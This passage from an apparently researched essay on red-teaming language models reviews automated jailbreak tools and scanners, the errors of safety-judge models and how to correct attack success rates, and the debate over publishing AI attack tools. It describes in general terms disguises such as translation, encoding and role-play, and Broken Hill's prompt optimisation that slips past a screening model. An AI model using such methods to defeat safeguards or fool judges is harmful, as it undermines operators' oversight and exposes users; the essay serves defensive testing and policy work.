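Retraining the model doesn't remove this problem. Microsoft attacked and retrained its small Phi-3 models in several rounds, but they remained vulnerable to new techniques (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*), much as Ranum's complaint about "penetrate and patch" would lead one to expect.

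One explanation, which Dheekonda and colleagues take from a 2023 paper by Wei and others, is that safety training fails in two ways. First, a model is trained to be helpful, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle. Most of it uses ordinary English, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request written in a rare language or in code.

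Scanner developers can respond by adding more disguises to the library, and commercial libraries are now very large. Dreadnode, the security company where Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers work, offers over 45 attack strategies and over 450 "transforms", which reword, translate, encode or otherwise disguise a request. That allows more than 20,000 pairings for each forbidden outcome, though not every pairing makes sense. No team will run them all against every product, so a person or a program has to choose which to run, and that choice can matter more than the size of the library.

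A fixed library of attacks is still worth running for the shop, because if an old attack works, any customer could find it with a search engine.

The main figures comparing automated and manual attacks come from a 2025 study by Mulla and others, which Dheekonda and colleagues summarise. The study covered 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent. Pearce and Landers also co-wrote the study, and their employer sells automation.

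A gap of 22 percentage points over so many attempts is unlikely to be chance, but automation may not explain all of it. Unless participants were randomly assigned their methods, those who wrote programs may have been more skilled, or may have automated the challenges that suited automation. In another paper from Dreadnode, Dawson and others (2025) tested language models as attackers on 70 challenges. The best model solved 61 per cent, and the models' efficiency advantage over people reached 5,000 times or more on hard challenges.

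These results seem to contradict WackoPicko, where students easily beat the machines, but the difference probably lies in the task. Programs have an advantage when the goal is clear and each attempt takes little effort. Whoever sets a challenge has already decided what counts as success, so a program can try thousands of variations until one works. People do better when the hard part is seeing that something is wrong, as on WackoPicko, where the testers had to notice for themselves that a coupon shouldn't work twice.

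That advantage may be shrinking. A web scanner from 2009 couldn't work out what a coupon was, but a language model can process a shop's refund rules and suggest ways to cheat. A challenge with one stated goal can't measure how much this helps, but someone could measure it by repeating the WackoPicko experiment with an AI product. They would plant a known set of faults, including some that look like normal behaviour, and have static scanners, attacking models and people search for them.

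Public competitions can't settle that question either. The competition that CAISI helped to analyse showed that determined people could fool every model in it, but a designer who had read the NCSC's advice would already have assumed that. The designer needs to know what happens when a fooled model tries to use its tools.

### From weeks to hours

Dheekonda and colleagues make the strongest recent claim for speed in a May 2026 paper subtitled "From Weeks to Hours". They argue that testers waste most of their time assembling attacks, disguises and scoring methods by hand, and then have to rebuild everything when it doesn't work. Their answer is an agent that conducts the test. A person describes the goal in ordinary words, and the agent chooses the attacks, writes the program that runs them, collects the results and sorts them by severity. The person can then ask it to try something else without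 explaining the target again.

In a demonstration, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a model Meta released in 2025. The test started from 68 forbidden outcomes, such as ransomware, phishing emails and biased job advertisements, and used three adaptive attack strategies. The agent combined each strategy with four disguises or none. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours. The person running the agent wrote no code. The reported success rate was about 85 per cent.

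In the comparison between weeks and hours, only the hours were measured. Nobody tested the same model by hand, or with garak or PyRIT, so the "weeks" are the company's account of how long such work usually takes. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their agent's choices with an expert's, which would take a controlled experiment. They also say that the test was short because it used few strategies and disguises, and that thorough assessments in their own work take days. The test covered 15 of the roughly 20,000 possible pairings.

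The 85 per cent success rate seems to include attacks that the model refused. It matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks, but the results list 401 attacks as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. If each finding comes from one attack, at least 152 findings must come from refused attacks. Exactly 152 findings have the lowest severity in the results, so these are probably the same ones. Counting only full jailbreaks, the success rate is 59.5 per cent.

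The rates for the three strategies are 100, 100 and 96 per cent, so the overall rate of 85 per cent cannot be their weighted average. The strategy rates must have a different denominator from the overall rate. Perhaps they measure the share of forbidden outcomes that each strategy reached at least once. That would be a legitimate measure, but comparing it with the overall rate would mislead a buyer.

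Duplicate alerts are a problem here too. The DAST tools on OpenMRS produced 34 alerts for each distinct fault. The agent's 573 findings concern at most 68 forbidden outcomes, since it tried the same outcomes with different strategies and disguises. Many of the findings may also share a cause. Disguises that gave the model a false role succeeded every time, according to the reported rates, so a developer might treat all those findings as one weakness in how the model responds to role-play. Dheekonda and colleagues don't group their findings by fault, so their results show many successful attacks but not how many faults were behind them.

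Llama Scout was also too easy a target to show whether the agent chooses its attacks well. Even undisguised attacks reportedly succeeded 80 per cent of the time. When attacks succeed this easily, careless and skilled testers get similar scores. A fairer trial would use a well-defended product and give a human expert, an ordinary scanner and the agent the same number of attempts.

The experiment shows that one person can run a large set of known adaptive attacks in an afternoon and get an organised record of the results. That is useful to a small team that would otherwise have done no attack testing. But the target was a model on its own, with no order database or refund tool, so the experiment can't show how well the agent would find the shop's most expensive weakness.

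Attack testing also provides little evidence about harm that occurs without an attacker. In one case, the model wrote a job advertisement for a software engineer in gendered language during a conversation designed to push it towards bias. A company that uses the model to write its advertisements would want to know how often it produces such language when asked normally. The success rates don't measure this, because all three strategies put pressure on the model, even in the runs without a disguise.

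### The missing design review

None of these experiments had one team review a product's design while another team attacked the product. They therefore can't settle the argument between attack testers and Shostack or McGraw, however many faults the attackers found, because a reviewer might have found the same ones. The four methods used on medical records are all applied during or after programming. Elder and colleagues took them from the earlier study, and they note that testing at this stage is more common in many industry settings than work on requirements and design.

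The closest thing to a comparison is another part of Austin's thesis, on the certification of medical records systems. American healthcare providers could earn government incentives for using certified systems. One of the main certification bodies had 286 criteria, of which 46 concerned security, mostly whether a system had certain features, such as encryption and passwords. Austin and his colleagues attacked OpenEMR and a commercial system and exploited common faults in the code that the certification tests would not have detected.

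Attack testing therefore did better than a checklist of security features. But a checklist is a weak substitute for a design review, because its questions are the same for every product. An engineer with a diagram of OpenEMR could have asked what stops one patient from changing another's record. Austin recommends adding that question to the certification tests as a "misuse case", a short description of something a user should not be able to do. Like an attacker, the writer of a misuse case starts with a bad outcome. But the writer can describe it before any code exists, and a tester can later try it on the finished product. For the shop, a misuse case would be a customer asking for a refund on someone else's order.

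The systematic tests also give the design-first side some support. The testers started from what a program was supposed to do, or from a standard for what it should prevent, and found faults that free exploration missed. In OpenMRS, 11 of the 37 faults were ones that no other method found. This support is only indirect, because the testers still attacked a running program.

A direct comparison would need an AI product that can use real tools and at least two equally skilled teams with equal time. One team would get the diagrams, the code and the developers' answers to its questions, and would send no hostile inputs. The other would get only the running product and any scanners it chose. A third could interview customers and staff about what had gone wrong for them. Independent judges would then merge findings with the same cause and rate their severity, without knowing which team had found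 what. If the researchers planted some of the faults, they could also count how many of these each team missed, but they would have to avoid planting only the kind that one method finds easily.

Such an experiment would take a lot of labor. The OpenMRS study covered one application and took four graduate students a combined 11 months of full-time work and 20 months of part-time work, plus the coursework of a large class. The shop can run a much smaller version. Before launch, one engineer could spend two days with the diagram while another spends two days attacking the assistant, without seeing each other's notes until both have finished.

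## How far a scan result can be trusted

Suppose the online shop scans its support assistant and the report shows 79 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. That count comes from the scanner's detector, and detectors make many mistakes, so somebody should check it before readers argue about what it means. One reader may take 79 successes as proof that the assistant is insecure, and would have taken zero as a sign that it was safe. Another may agree with "No Security Meter for AI" and doubt that any such number measures security.

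### The first hands-on comparison

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues ran four free scanners against Llama 3 8B, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Besides garak and PyRIT, they used Giskard, which can use a language model to write attacks that fit a description of the target, and Meta's CyberSecEval, which mainly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code. The scanners sent about 5,000 prompts. There was no list of correct verdicts, so the researchers labelled over 1,000 responses by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

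All four scanners made notable errors. Brokman and colleagues report the worst margin of error, 26 per cent, for garak on prompts that try to draw out biased or offensive text, often by giving the model a passage to continue. They say this corresponds to misclassifying 37 per cent of successful attacks. They rate PyRIT's detectors, which are language models, as the most reliable. That ranking is less certain than it looks, because the results include a margin of 0.1 per cent for a PyRIT category with only 20 attacks, where a single misclassification would be 5 per cent. Some of the smallest margins may therefore be fractions with a percentage sign added by mistake.

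The versions tested, garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, date from the second half of 2024. Both tools have changed a great deal since, so the 37 per cent figure doesn't describe a current product. The kinds of mistake that Brokman and colleagues found have outlasted those versions.

### Why text matching and model judges err differently

A text-matching detector applies a fixed rule to the words of a reply and ignores their meaning, so it can count too many successes or too few, depending on the rule. A search for phrases of refusal, like the one in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, counts gibberish as a successful attack. A search for a marker that a compromised model should print will miss a reply that prints the marker slightly differently. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, a garak detector missed a success because the reply left out a colon. A Giskard detector treated the word "unethical"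 as a refusal, and so passed a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. The shop's own probe could wrongly count a refusal as a success if the assistant quoted the marker phrase while refusing.

These mistakes are at least consistent. Anyone can read the rule, see why it went wrong and correct it.

A language model used as a judge can recognise a refusal in almost any wording, but it may apply its instructions badly. One reply to a PyRIT attack contained a refusal followed by the forbidden advice. The judge's explanation mentioned the advice but concluded that any refusal made the whole reply safe. In a Giskard test, the model that writes the judge's requirements invented a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems. The judge then failed a plain refusal to help with hacking because it didn't offer a way to report problems.

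Style can also mislead a model judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as a different output style, could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful replies that a judge missed. When they altered the replies to deceive the judges, some judges rated every harmful reply as safe.

Model judges differ in the direction of their errors. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, annotators and a model judge labelled the same 500 replies. The judge missed three of the 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a refusal, then gave harmless information on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, flagged many harmless answers, while a GPT judge raised far fewer false alarms.

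The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite problem, wrongly flagging only 2.3 per cent of failed attacks but missing 23.6 per cent of successful ones. It combines three model judgements and counts an attack as successful only if the reply complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's subject and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. Requiring all three makes false alarms rare, but the evaluator can miss a real success that fails any one of them.

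### Later tests

Some of the Fujitsu researchers behind the 2024 comparison later tested garak again. In *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), they kept the attacks and replies from a run of version 0.13.2 and changed only the detectors. They replaced garak's own detectors, most of which match text, with a language model, Grok-4.1, given a general description of what counts as a successful attack. The two methods gave different verdicts on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six categories. Reported scores could vary by up to 33 per cent in either direction.

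In the category for misleading claims, the two judges disagreed about 97 per cent of the replies. Two judges tossing coins would disagree only half the time, so these two seem to have been using different definitions of success rather than judging carelessly. A judge with only a general description may not know what a particular probe was trying to provoke. Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a referee and found that their approach raised accuracy from 72 to 89 per cent. They checked the referee against some human labels, but the 89 per cent still mostly measures agreement between models.

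According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, its developers now also measure each detector's precision (the share of its hits that are real) and recall (the share of real hits that it finds). The correct answers used to judge the detectors come partly from people and partly from language models, and the developers have not evaluated every detector. When precision and recall figures are available, garak accounts for detector errors in the confidence interval for a success rate. Otherwise, it treats the detector as perfect, so the interval covers only chance variation and may leave out the larger source of error.

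The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four model judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some subjects the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

The title overstates the finding, however. Another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 replies as harmful, and by the paper's counts people agreed about only 1,437 of them. The labellers never saw the plain refusals that make up much of an ordinary scan. The finding that the judges were close to guessing therefore applies only to the hard cases. That is still a problem for a tester who hopes to settle a scanner's doubtful hits by asking a second model.

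Human labels contain mistakes as well. In the leaderboard study, the human label and the evaluator's verdict differed on 84 of 600 replies. Reviewers rechecked those 84 without seeing either one and overturned 18 of the human labels. Because they rechecked only the disagreements, any mistake that a labeller and the evaluator had both made stayed in the data, and the review could only raise the rate of agreement, which went from 86 to 89 per cent.

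### Correcting the shop's 79 successes

Suppose that 50 of the shop's 1,000 attempts truly succeeded. The detector catches 63 per cent of them, as it would with the worst error rate in the 2024 comparison, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 31.5 | 18.5 | 50 |
| Attack failed | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
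| Total | 79 | 921 | 1,000 |

The reported success rate is 7.9 per cent, but the true rate is 5 per cent, and only about 40 per cent of the reported successes are real. The detector still classifies about 93 per cent of attempts correctly. False alarms outnumber real successes because there are 19 failed attacks for every successful one, so even a small error rate on the failures produces many false alarms.

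For the same reason, a detector's published grade may not apply to a particular scan. Garak grades detectors by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The shop's detector would score 0.75 ("good" on garak's scale) on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, but it scores only 0.49 ("moderate") in the shop's scan.

A tester can correct the count by reading some of the replies. She reads all 79 that the detector flagged and finds about 32 real successes. She then reads a random 300 of the 921 it passed and finds, say, six successes it missed. At that rate, the 921 contain about 18, which brings the total to about 50, or 5 per cent. Because the estimate of missed successes rests on only six cases, the true total could plausibly be from about 40 to 70. That range is still below the 79 in the report, and she has read 379 replies instead of 1,000.

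Reading only the hits would not be enough. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies success rates by the share of hits that are real, which here would give just over 3 per cent. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the detector missed.

If the tester already knows the detector's error rates from an earlier labelled sample, she can use a formula instead. Let *s* be the true success rate, *t* the share of successes that the detector catches and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

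*r* = *t* *s* + *f* (1 − *s*),

and solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

For the shop, this is (0.079 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05), or 5 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on the same two error rates, with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the labelled sample and the test. The labelled sample matters a lot when successes are rare. If the detector's false-alarm rate were 4 per cent instead of 5, the shop's estimate would rise to 6.6 per cent, and at 6 per cent it would fall to 3.3 per cent.

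The error rates also depend on how testers choose the labelled sample. Timm and colleagues labelled roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies from the two models that failed most often. In a run with far fewer flags, their evaluator would probably miss more than 23.6 per cent of successful attacks, because a larger share of those attacks would be among the unflagged replies. The shop's tester avoids this problem by checking the two groups separately and scaling each result up to the size of its group.

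### What a clean scan proves

Suppose the scanner makes 300 independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, as before, gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1 per cent on their success rate. A 1 per cent success rate would still be high enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The limit is higher if the attempts weren't independent. Suppose the scanner sent 30 prompts ten times each, and the assistant gives much the same answer every time it sees the same prompt. The test then amounts to about 30 attempts, and the limit is about 10 per cent. The limit also rises if the detector misses successful attempts. If it catches only 63 per cent of them, the limit after 300 clean results is about 1.6 per cent instead of 1.

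Some attempts may not have tested anything. *Agentic Security* (2026) cites a report on PyRIT's public issue tracker. According to the report's title, the tool's scorers treated errors and blocked replies as failed attacks. If 100 of the shop's 300 attempts had ended in a connection error, only 200 would count and the limit would be 1.5 per cent. Garak excludes replies it cannot score from the total. If it can score none of the replies for an attack goal, its report shows 0 out of 0 instead of a pass.

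A scan can also report suspiciously few problems. A detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe replies should raise about 15 false alarms in 300 safe replies. If it raises none, most likely the scanner never reached the assistant or the detector isn't working.

The limit also applies only to attacks that the scanner tried, and the leaderboard study shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play and encodings. A program put together 1,000 combinations of them at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations (1.8 per cent) were universal, compared with 231 of the tester's (46 per cent). A statistical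 analysis of the random combinations alone would not have revealed the tester's higher rate.

Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that the models are secure, and they didn't include adaptive attacks. If a universal jailbreak exists for either model, they are 95 per cent confident that finding it would cost an attacker at least $14,200. But this assumes the attacker uses the same tools and tries combinations at random. Someone with a better idea could spend much less.

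### Why two success rates may not be comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object to how people compare attack success rates, but not to testing that only seeks an example of a successful attack. In their view, a comparison is meaningful if the two rates estimate things worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. They liken many published results to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

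Reported success rates often differ because one method had more attempts than another. In one study of an old Llama 2 model, researchers reported a success rate of 89 per cent for their own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival. Their method produced 392 replies to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the rival produced one. With 392 tries, a request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once.

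Chouldechova and colleagues then sent another Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had reported 88 per cent for the best of its 17 jailbreaks. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repetition.

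Two tests can also differ in their goals. Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

People also define a successful attack differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a partial answer with heavy caveats as harmful. Those in the leaderboard study rejected hedged or generic answers and wanted specific guidance that an attacker could act on. The same reply could therefore raise the success rate in one study and lower it in the other.

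A comparison of two systems can go wrong even when it uses the same attacks and the same judge for both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. Suppose the judge catches 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on system A, while on system B the figures are 90 and 30 per cent. The reported attack success rate is then 46 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B, although the systems are equally secure. This can happen in practice because models refuse in different ways. Other researchers had noticed that their judges often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

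Testers therefore can't simply measure a judge's errors on one model and use them to correct the results for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) accepts using the same error rates for both models only with a justification. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest error left after correction can put the wrong one ahead.

These objections apply to Brokman and colleagues' own comparison of attacks. Against Command-R, garak's jailbreaks succeeded 73 per cent of the time and PyRIT's 8 per cent, and the researchers concluded that garak's attacks were of the highest quality. But the two tools sent different prompts and each scored its attacks with its own detector, so we can't tell from those numbers how much of the gap, if any, is due to better attacks.

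The shop can more easily compare its assistant before and after a change, because it can keep the same prompts, number of attempts and detector. But if the new version words its refusals differently, the detector's error rates may change, so the tester should read a sample of replies from both scans.

### What a usable report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define what they are measuring and to publish the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* adds that a report should state whether its rates are raw or corrected, and which sources of uncertainty its intervals cover. Brokman and colleagues want regulators to set a minimum accuracy for detectors. If a scanner's detector fell below that minimum for a class of weakness, nobody could claim to have tested for that class with the scanner, however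 many attacks it sent.

For the shop's scan, a usable report might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Staging copy of the assistant, with its model version, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Definition of success | The assistant promises or issues a refund on somebody else's order |
| Attacks | Fixed prompts typed into the chat |
| Attempts | 100 prompts, ten times each, with no errors or blocked replies |
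| Detector | Name, version and settings |
| Raw result | 79 hits in 1,000 attempts |
| Hand check | 32 of the 79 hits were real; six of 300 unflagged replies were missed successes |
| Corrected result | About 50 successes, plausibly 40 to 70; the range covers only the uncertainty from the hand check |
| Not tested | Adaptive attacks, text planted in delivery notes, wrongly refused refunds |

The tester should attach transcripts of the 38 successes she confirmed and the matching payment records, so that an engineer can start work on the refund tool before anyone has settled the exact rate.

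## The arguments for publishing AI attack tools and for restricting them

Anyone can download garak, including a customer who wants to collect refunds on other people's orders. Security specialists have argued since at least 1995 about releasing tools that attackers can also use. That year, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, the network scanner that followed their 1993 paper.

### SATAN and its critics

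SATAN looked for common weaknesses in networked machines and reported them without exploiting them. Each finding came with a tutorial on the problem and how to fix it. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), which they posted online a month before the release, Farmer and Venema admitted that the program was "a two-edged sword", but said that the weaknesses were well known and that intruders already had much more capable tools. Farmer and Venema had such tools too but did not plan to give them away, so even they distinguished between releasing a program that finds weaknesses and releasing one that exploits them.

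Their critics expected a disaster. Erickson (1995), in *Call Me Irresponsible*, an editorial in a programmers' magazine, quotes the head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team, who compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. A consultant at the research institute SRI compared it to giving away rocket launchers. Brown (1995) gave a better reason for concern in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet*. He wrote that every flaw on SATAN's list was already public, but in practice only dedicated administrators had known where to find the information, and now anyone could have it. *SUMMARY :SATAN*, a post on a mailing list for system managers, relayed the further worry that SATAN's checks could be turned into actual break-ins with little work.

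Farmer himself expected "serious damage to some people", but he thought the program would make administrators more careful. Defenders had some warning, because the CERT Coordination Center (1995), which helped organisations deal with break-ins, reviewed a test version and published an advisory before the release. Somebody also wrote Courtney, a program that detects SATAN's probes. Keeping SATAN private would not have stopped every criminal from getting it, because the intruder Kevin Mitnick had already taken an early copy from Farmer's machine.

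Farmer lost his job as head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over the release of SATAN. Erickson and Brown both write that the company fired him, though Brown also quotes Farmer's version, that the two sides came to "a mutual agreement" to get away from each other. Farmer gave more detail almost twenty years later, in Farrow (2014), *Interview with Dan Farmer*. He had told his boss about SATAN before he took the job, but a vice president and some lawyers said they knew nothing about it. They told him he could release it only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, not release it at all, or leave. He left and went back to his previous employer, Sun Microsystems.

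Farmer said in the same interview that the internet had survived. Its survival refutes the rocket-launcher comparison, but it doesn't show whether SATAN prevented more break-ins than it helped to cause.

### The dispute of 2019

The argument flared up again in 2019, mostly on Twitter, this time over offensive tools in general, meaning software for carrying out attacks, whether the user is an authorised tester or a criminal. Many of the free ones went much further than SATAN. Mimikatz, for example, extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory, and PowerShell Empire lets an intruder control machines he has already broken into.

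Andrew Thompson, who worked for the security company FireEye, started the dispute. In a message quoted by Miessler in *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, he accepted that attack testing improves security and that offensive tools help testers. But he objected to putting the tools on the open internet. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a post in his defence, argues that attackers have limited time and money, and that a free tool lets them spend on attacking people what they would have spent on building it.

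Bejtlich, in *Security community tools help intruders*, adds that free tools make it harder to identify an attacker, because anyone could have used them. He also doubts the usual excuse that researchers only recreate what the best criminal and government groups already have. He thinks that by 2019 public researchers were at least as good as many of those groups, so some groups may have gained certain capabilities only when someone published them, and publication gives those capabilities to petty criminals too.

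The fullest reply is *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, which argues that restrictions don't work. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates an intruder, checks its buyers, yet the post claims most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet run pirated copies. Even the US National Security Agency lost control of its hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published. The post says many organisations then installed the patches in time to escape WannaCry, a destructive ransomware program. But WannaCry spread using one of the leaked tools, so the example shows the harm a leak can do as well as how hard leaks are to prevent.

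The post also argues that a criminal who uses a well-known tool is easier to catch, because makers of security software study the tool and learn to recognise it. *Adding to the Dialogue* replies that this helps only organisations that can act on the information, and that most can barely manage the basics. Miessler says Bejtlich's side in the same debate cited a survey in which 35 per cent of organisations with a chief information officer had no security staff.

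Another objection is that nobody can define what to restrict. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), an outline of the arguments on each side, points out that antivirus programs and Skype also contain code that conceals or evades. If the law went by a tool's stated purpose, its developer could avoid the restriction by renaming it. The outline also says that no one could enforce compulsory sharing, because private techniques are hidden by default.

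*Adding to the Dialogue* accepts that restrictions would shut some people out, but argues that this isn't always bad. Doctors control access to some medicines but not others, and vetted professionals could control access to some tools in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because people who get a tool can copy it and post it online, which they can't do with a pill.

Miessler's view is the most useful for AI. He favours more tools wherever defenders can learn from an attack and improve, and is willing to discuss controls where they can't. He thinks the two sides confused the claim that the tools are too good for anyone to resist with the claim that most organisations are too weak to resist much at all. Restricting the most powerful tools would address the first claim. The second is mainly a reason to help the weak organisations, although fewer free attack tools might give them some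 relief in the meantime.

### Why publish tools that attack AI

Advocates of publishing AI attack tools can repeat Farmer and Venema's claim that attackers already have their own tools. The claim is stronger for language models than it was for networks, because an attacker, such as a thief who wants a refund, can start by typing a message. Inie and colleagues found artists and game designers who had taught themselves to attack ChatGPT within weeks of its launch.

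The shop has a harder job. Derczynski and colleagues note that few people have the skills to attack language models. Before garak, a tester often had to find the code behind a research paper, if its authors had published any, and adapt it to her own system. A company the size of OpenAI can pay people to do this, but the shop cannot. Restricting scanners might therefore hurt the shop more than the thief.

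Outsiders can also check a public tool. Brokman and colleagues could measure how often garak's detectors were wrong because they could run the program and read its rules. If garak had been a private service, its customers might have trusted the bad detectors for years. A customer who doubts an AI company's safety claims also needs a tool to test them. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* describes ethical hacking as a way to disprove companies' claims that their products are secure.

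Publication can also force companies to act. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, recall that in the early 2000s software companies often delayed announcing flaws or threatened to sue the people who found them. Some researchers responded by publishing without telling the company first. Others now set deadlines. Google's Project Zero gives a company 90 days to release a fix and normally waits 30 more before it publishes the details. Tools can add to the pressure. According to the 2019 outline, Mimikatz led Microsoft to develop Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects passwords from the kind of theft Mimikatz carries out.

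Dark Reading's *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source* reports that researchers at the security company Zenity used PowerPwn, a free attack tool they wrote, to find five vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot. Because the researchers were using their own tool, the case shows that attack tools find flaws, which few people dispute, but not that publishing one led to more fixes.

### What garak's ethics statement supports

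In the garak paper, Derczynski and colleagues concede that releasing the tool may at first help malicious users attack language models more successfully. They expect a net benefit in the end, because finding weaknesses tends to make systems safer "when they are reported". They also write that releasing exploits has encouraged research into defences for ordinary software, and that AI applications lack such research.

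They cite one work for each claim. The first, *Vulnerability disclosure mechanisms* (Ahmed, Deokar and Lee, 2021), concerns ways of disclosing flaws, with or without a market. The second is *Katie Moussouris: Vulnerability Disclosure and Security Workforce Development* (Blakley and Cranor, 2023). Moussouris is a well-known designer of programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Judging by their titles, both works are about disclosure, which usually means telling a company or the public about a particular flaw. That differs from publishing a program that lets strangers find and exploit flaws in other people's products. The benefits of disclosure may also apply to publishing such a program, but the statement contains no argument that they do.

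The condition about reporting also matters, because an engineer at the shop who runs garak will probably tell someone what she finds, while a thief won't. Garak can upload findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit, but only if the user chooses to. The statement therefore gives good reasons to hope for a net benefit but little evidence of one. Its instruction to use garak only with proper authorisation is sound advice, but it won't stop a criminal.

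### Why restrict them

A packaged tool lowers the skill an attacker needs, but how much depends on the attack. It saves the user only a web search if the attack is a famous jailbreak, but far more work if the attack has to be computed. Broken Hill, which the consultancy Bishop Fox released in 2024, runs a copy of the target model on the user's own machine. It changes a prompt a few characters at a time, keeping changes that bring the model closer to the answer the user wants. The finished prompt can work on other copies of the same model, and according to Bishop Fox it can get past a second model that screens for attacks. The method came from published research, but turning such research into a reliable program takes knowledge that most criminals lack. Derczynski and colleagues want garak to let non-experts assess a model quickly, which would also help non-experts who want to attack one.

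A weakness in a model may also have no quick fix. Project Zero's 90-day deadline makes sense because a software company can usually write a patch in that time, but the NCSC warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. If publication pressures a company that can't solve the problem, its customers bear the risk and get little in return.

This objection is weaker for the shop than it first appears, because once its refund tool checks who owns an order, the published prompts no longer get anyone a stranger's refund. The objection is much stronger for jailbreaks, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to write malware, because the answer itself is harmful and no ownership check can make it harmless.

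One method may also work on many products. Derczynski and colleagues describe some of garak's automatically generated attacks as "highly transferable", meaning that an attack made for one model often works on another. Many shops also rent the same few models, so a single finding can expose all their assistants. A flaw in a popular software library also affects many products, but its maintainers can at least issue a corrected version for everyone to install.

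A newer reason for caution is that language models train on published attack techniques and help people carry them out. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who heads the company's attack simulations, recalls that criminals used to need time to set up a lab and work out why their first attempts at a published technique failed, and defenders could use that time. Fussell has generally thought that sharing does more good than harm, but he expects the most advanced work to move into private groups. He admits that newcomers would then find it harder to learn, and that companies that rely on public research to detect attacks would need to find partners.

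### Choosing what to release

Most people who publish attack research withhold something, as Farmer and Venema did. After the 2019 dispute, Caudill (2020) wrote in *Utilitarian Nightmare* that no single rule will suit every tool. He would judge each release by its consequences for users, whatever the researcher's motives. His questions include whether an attacker of average skill could manage without the tool, whether a patch or workaround exists, and whether users could find out they are at risk if nobody released the tool. He doesn't claim the answers settle everything. He once published the flaws in a piece of ransomware that let victims break its encryption. Doing so also showed the criminals what to fix, and he is still not sure that publishing was ethical.

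His questions separate some cases in AI. The table uses them to compare a collection of famous jailbreaks with a program that generates new attacks on many models. The answers are inferences. The tool garak contains elements of both.

| Question, after Caudill | Famous jailbreaks | Generator of new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Could an average attacker manage without it? | Yes | Probably not |
| Can users protect themselves? | Often, with a newer model | Partly, by limiting what a fooled model can do |
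| Would release bring a fix sooner? | There is little left to fix | For the attacks it generates, perhaps; for the whole class, no |
| Could product owners test for the weakness without it? | Yes, with some effort | Only with expert help |

There is little reason to withhold the famous jailbreaks. It is hard to decide whether to release the attack generator, because the people who most need it for defence couldn't build it themselves.

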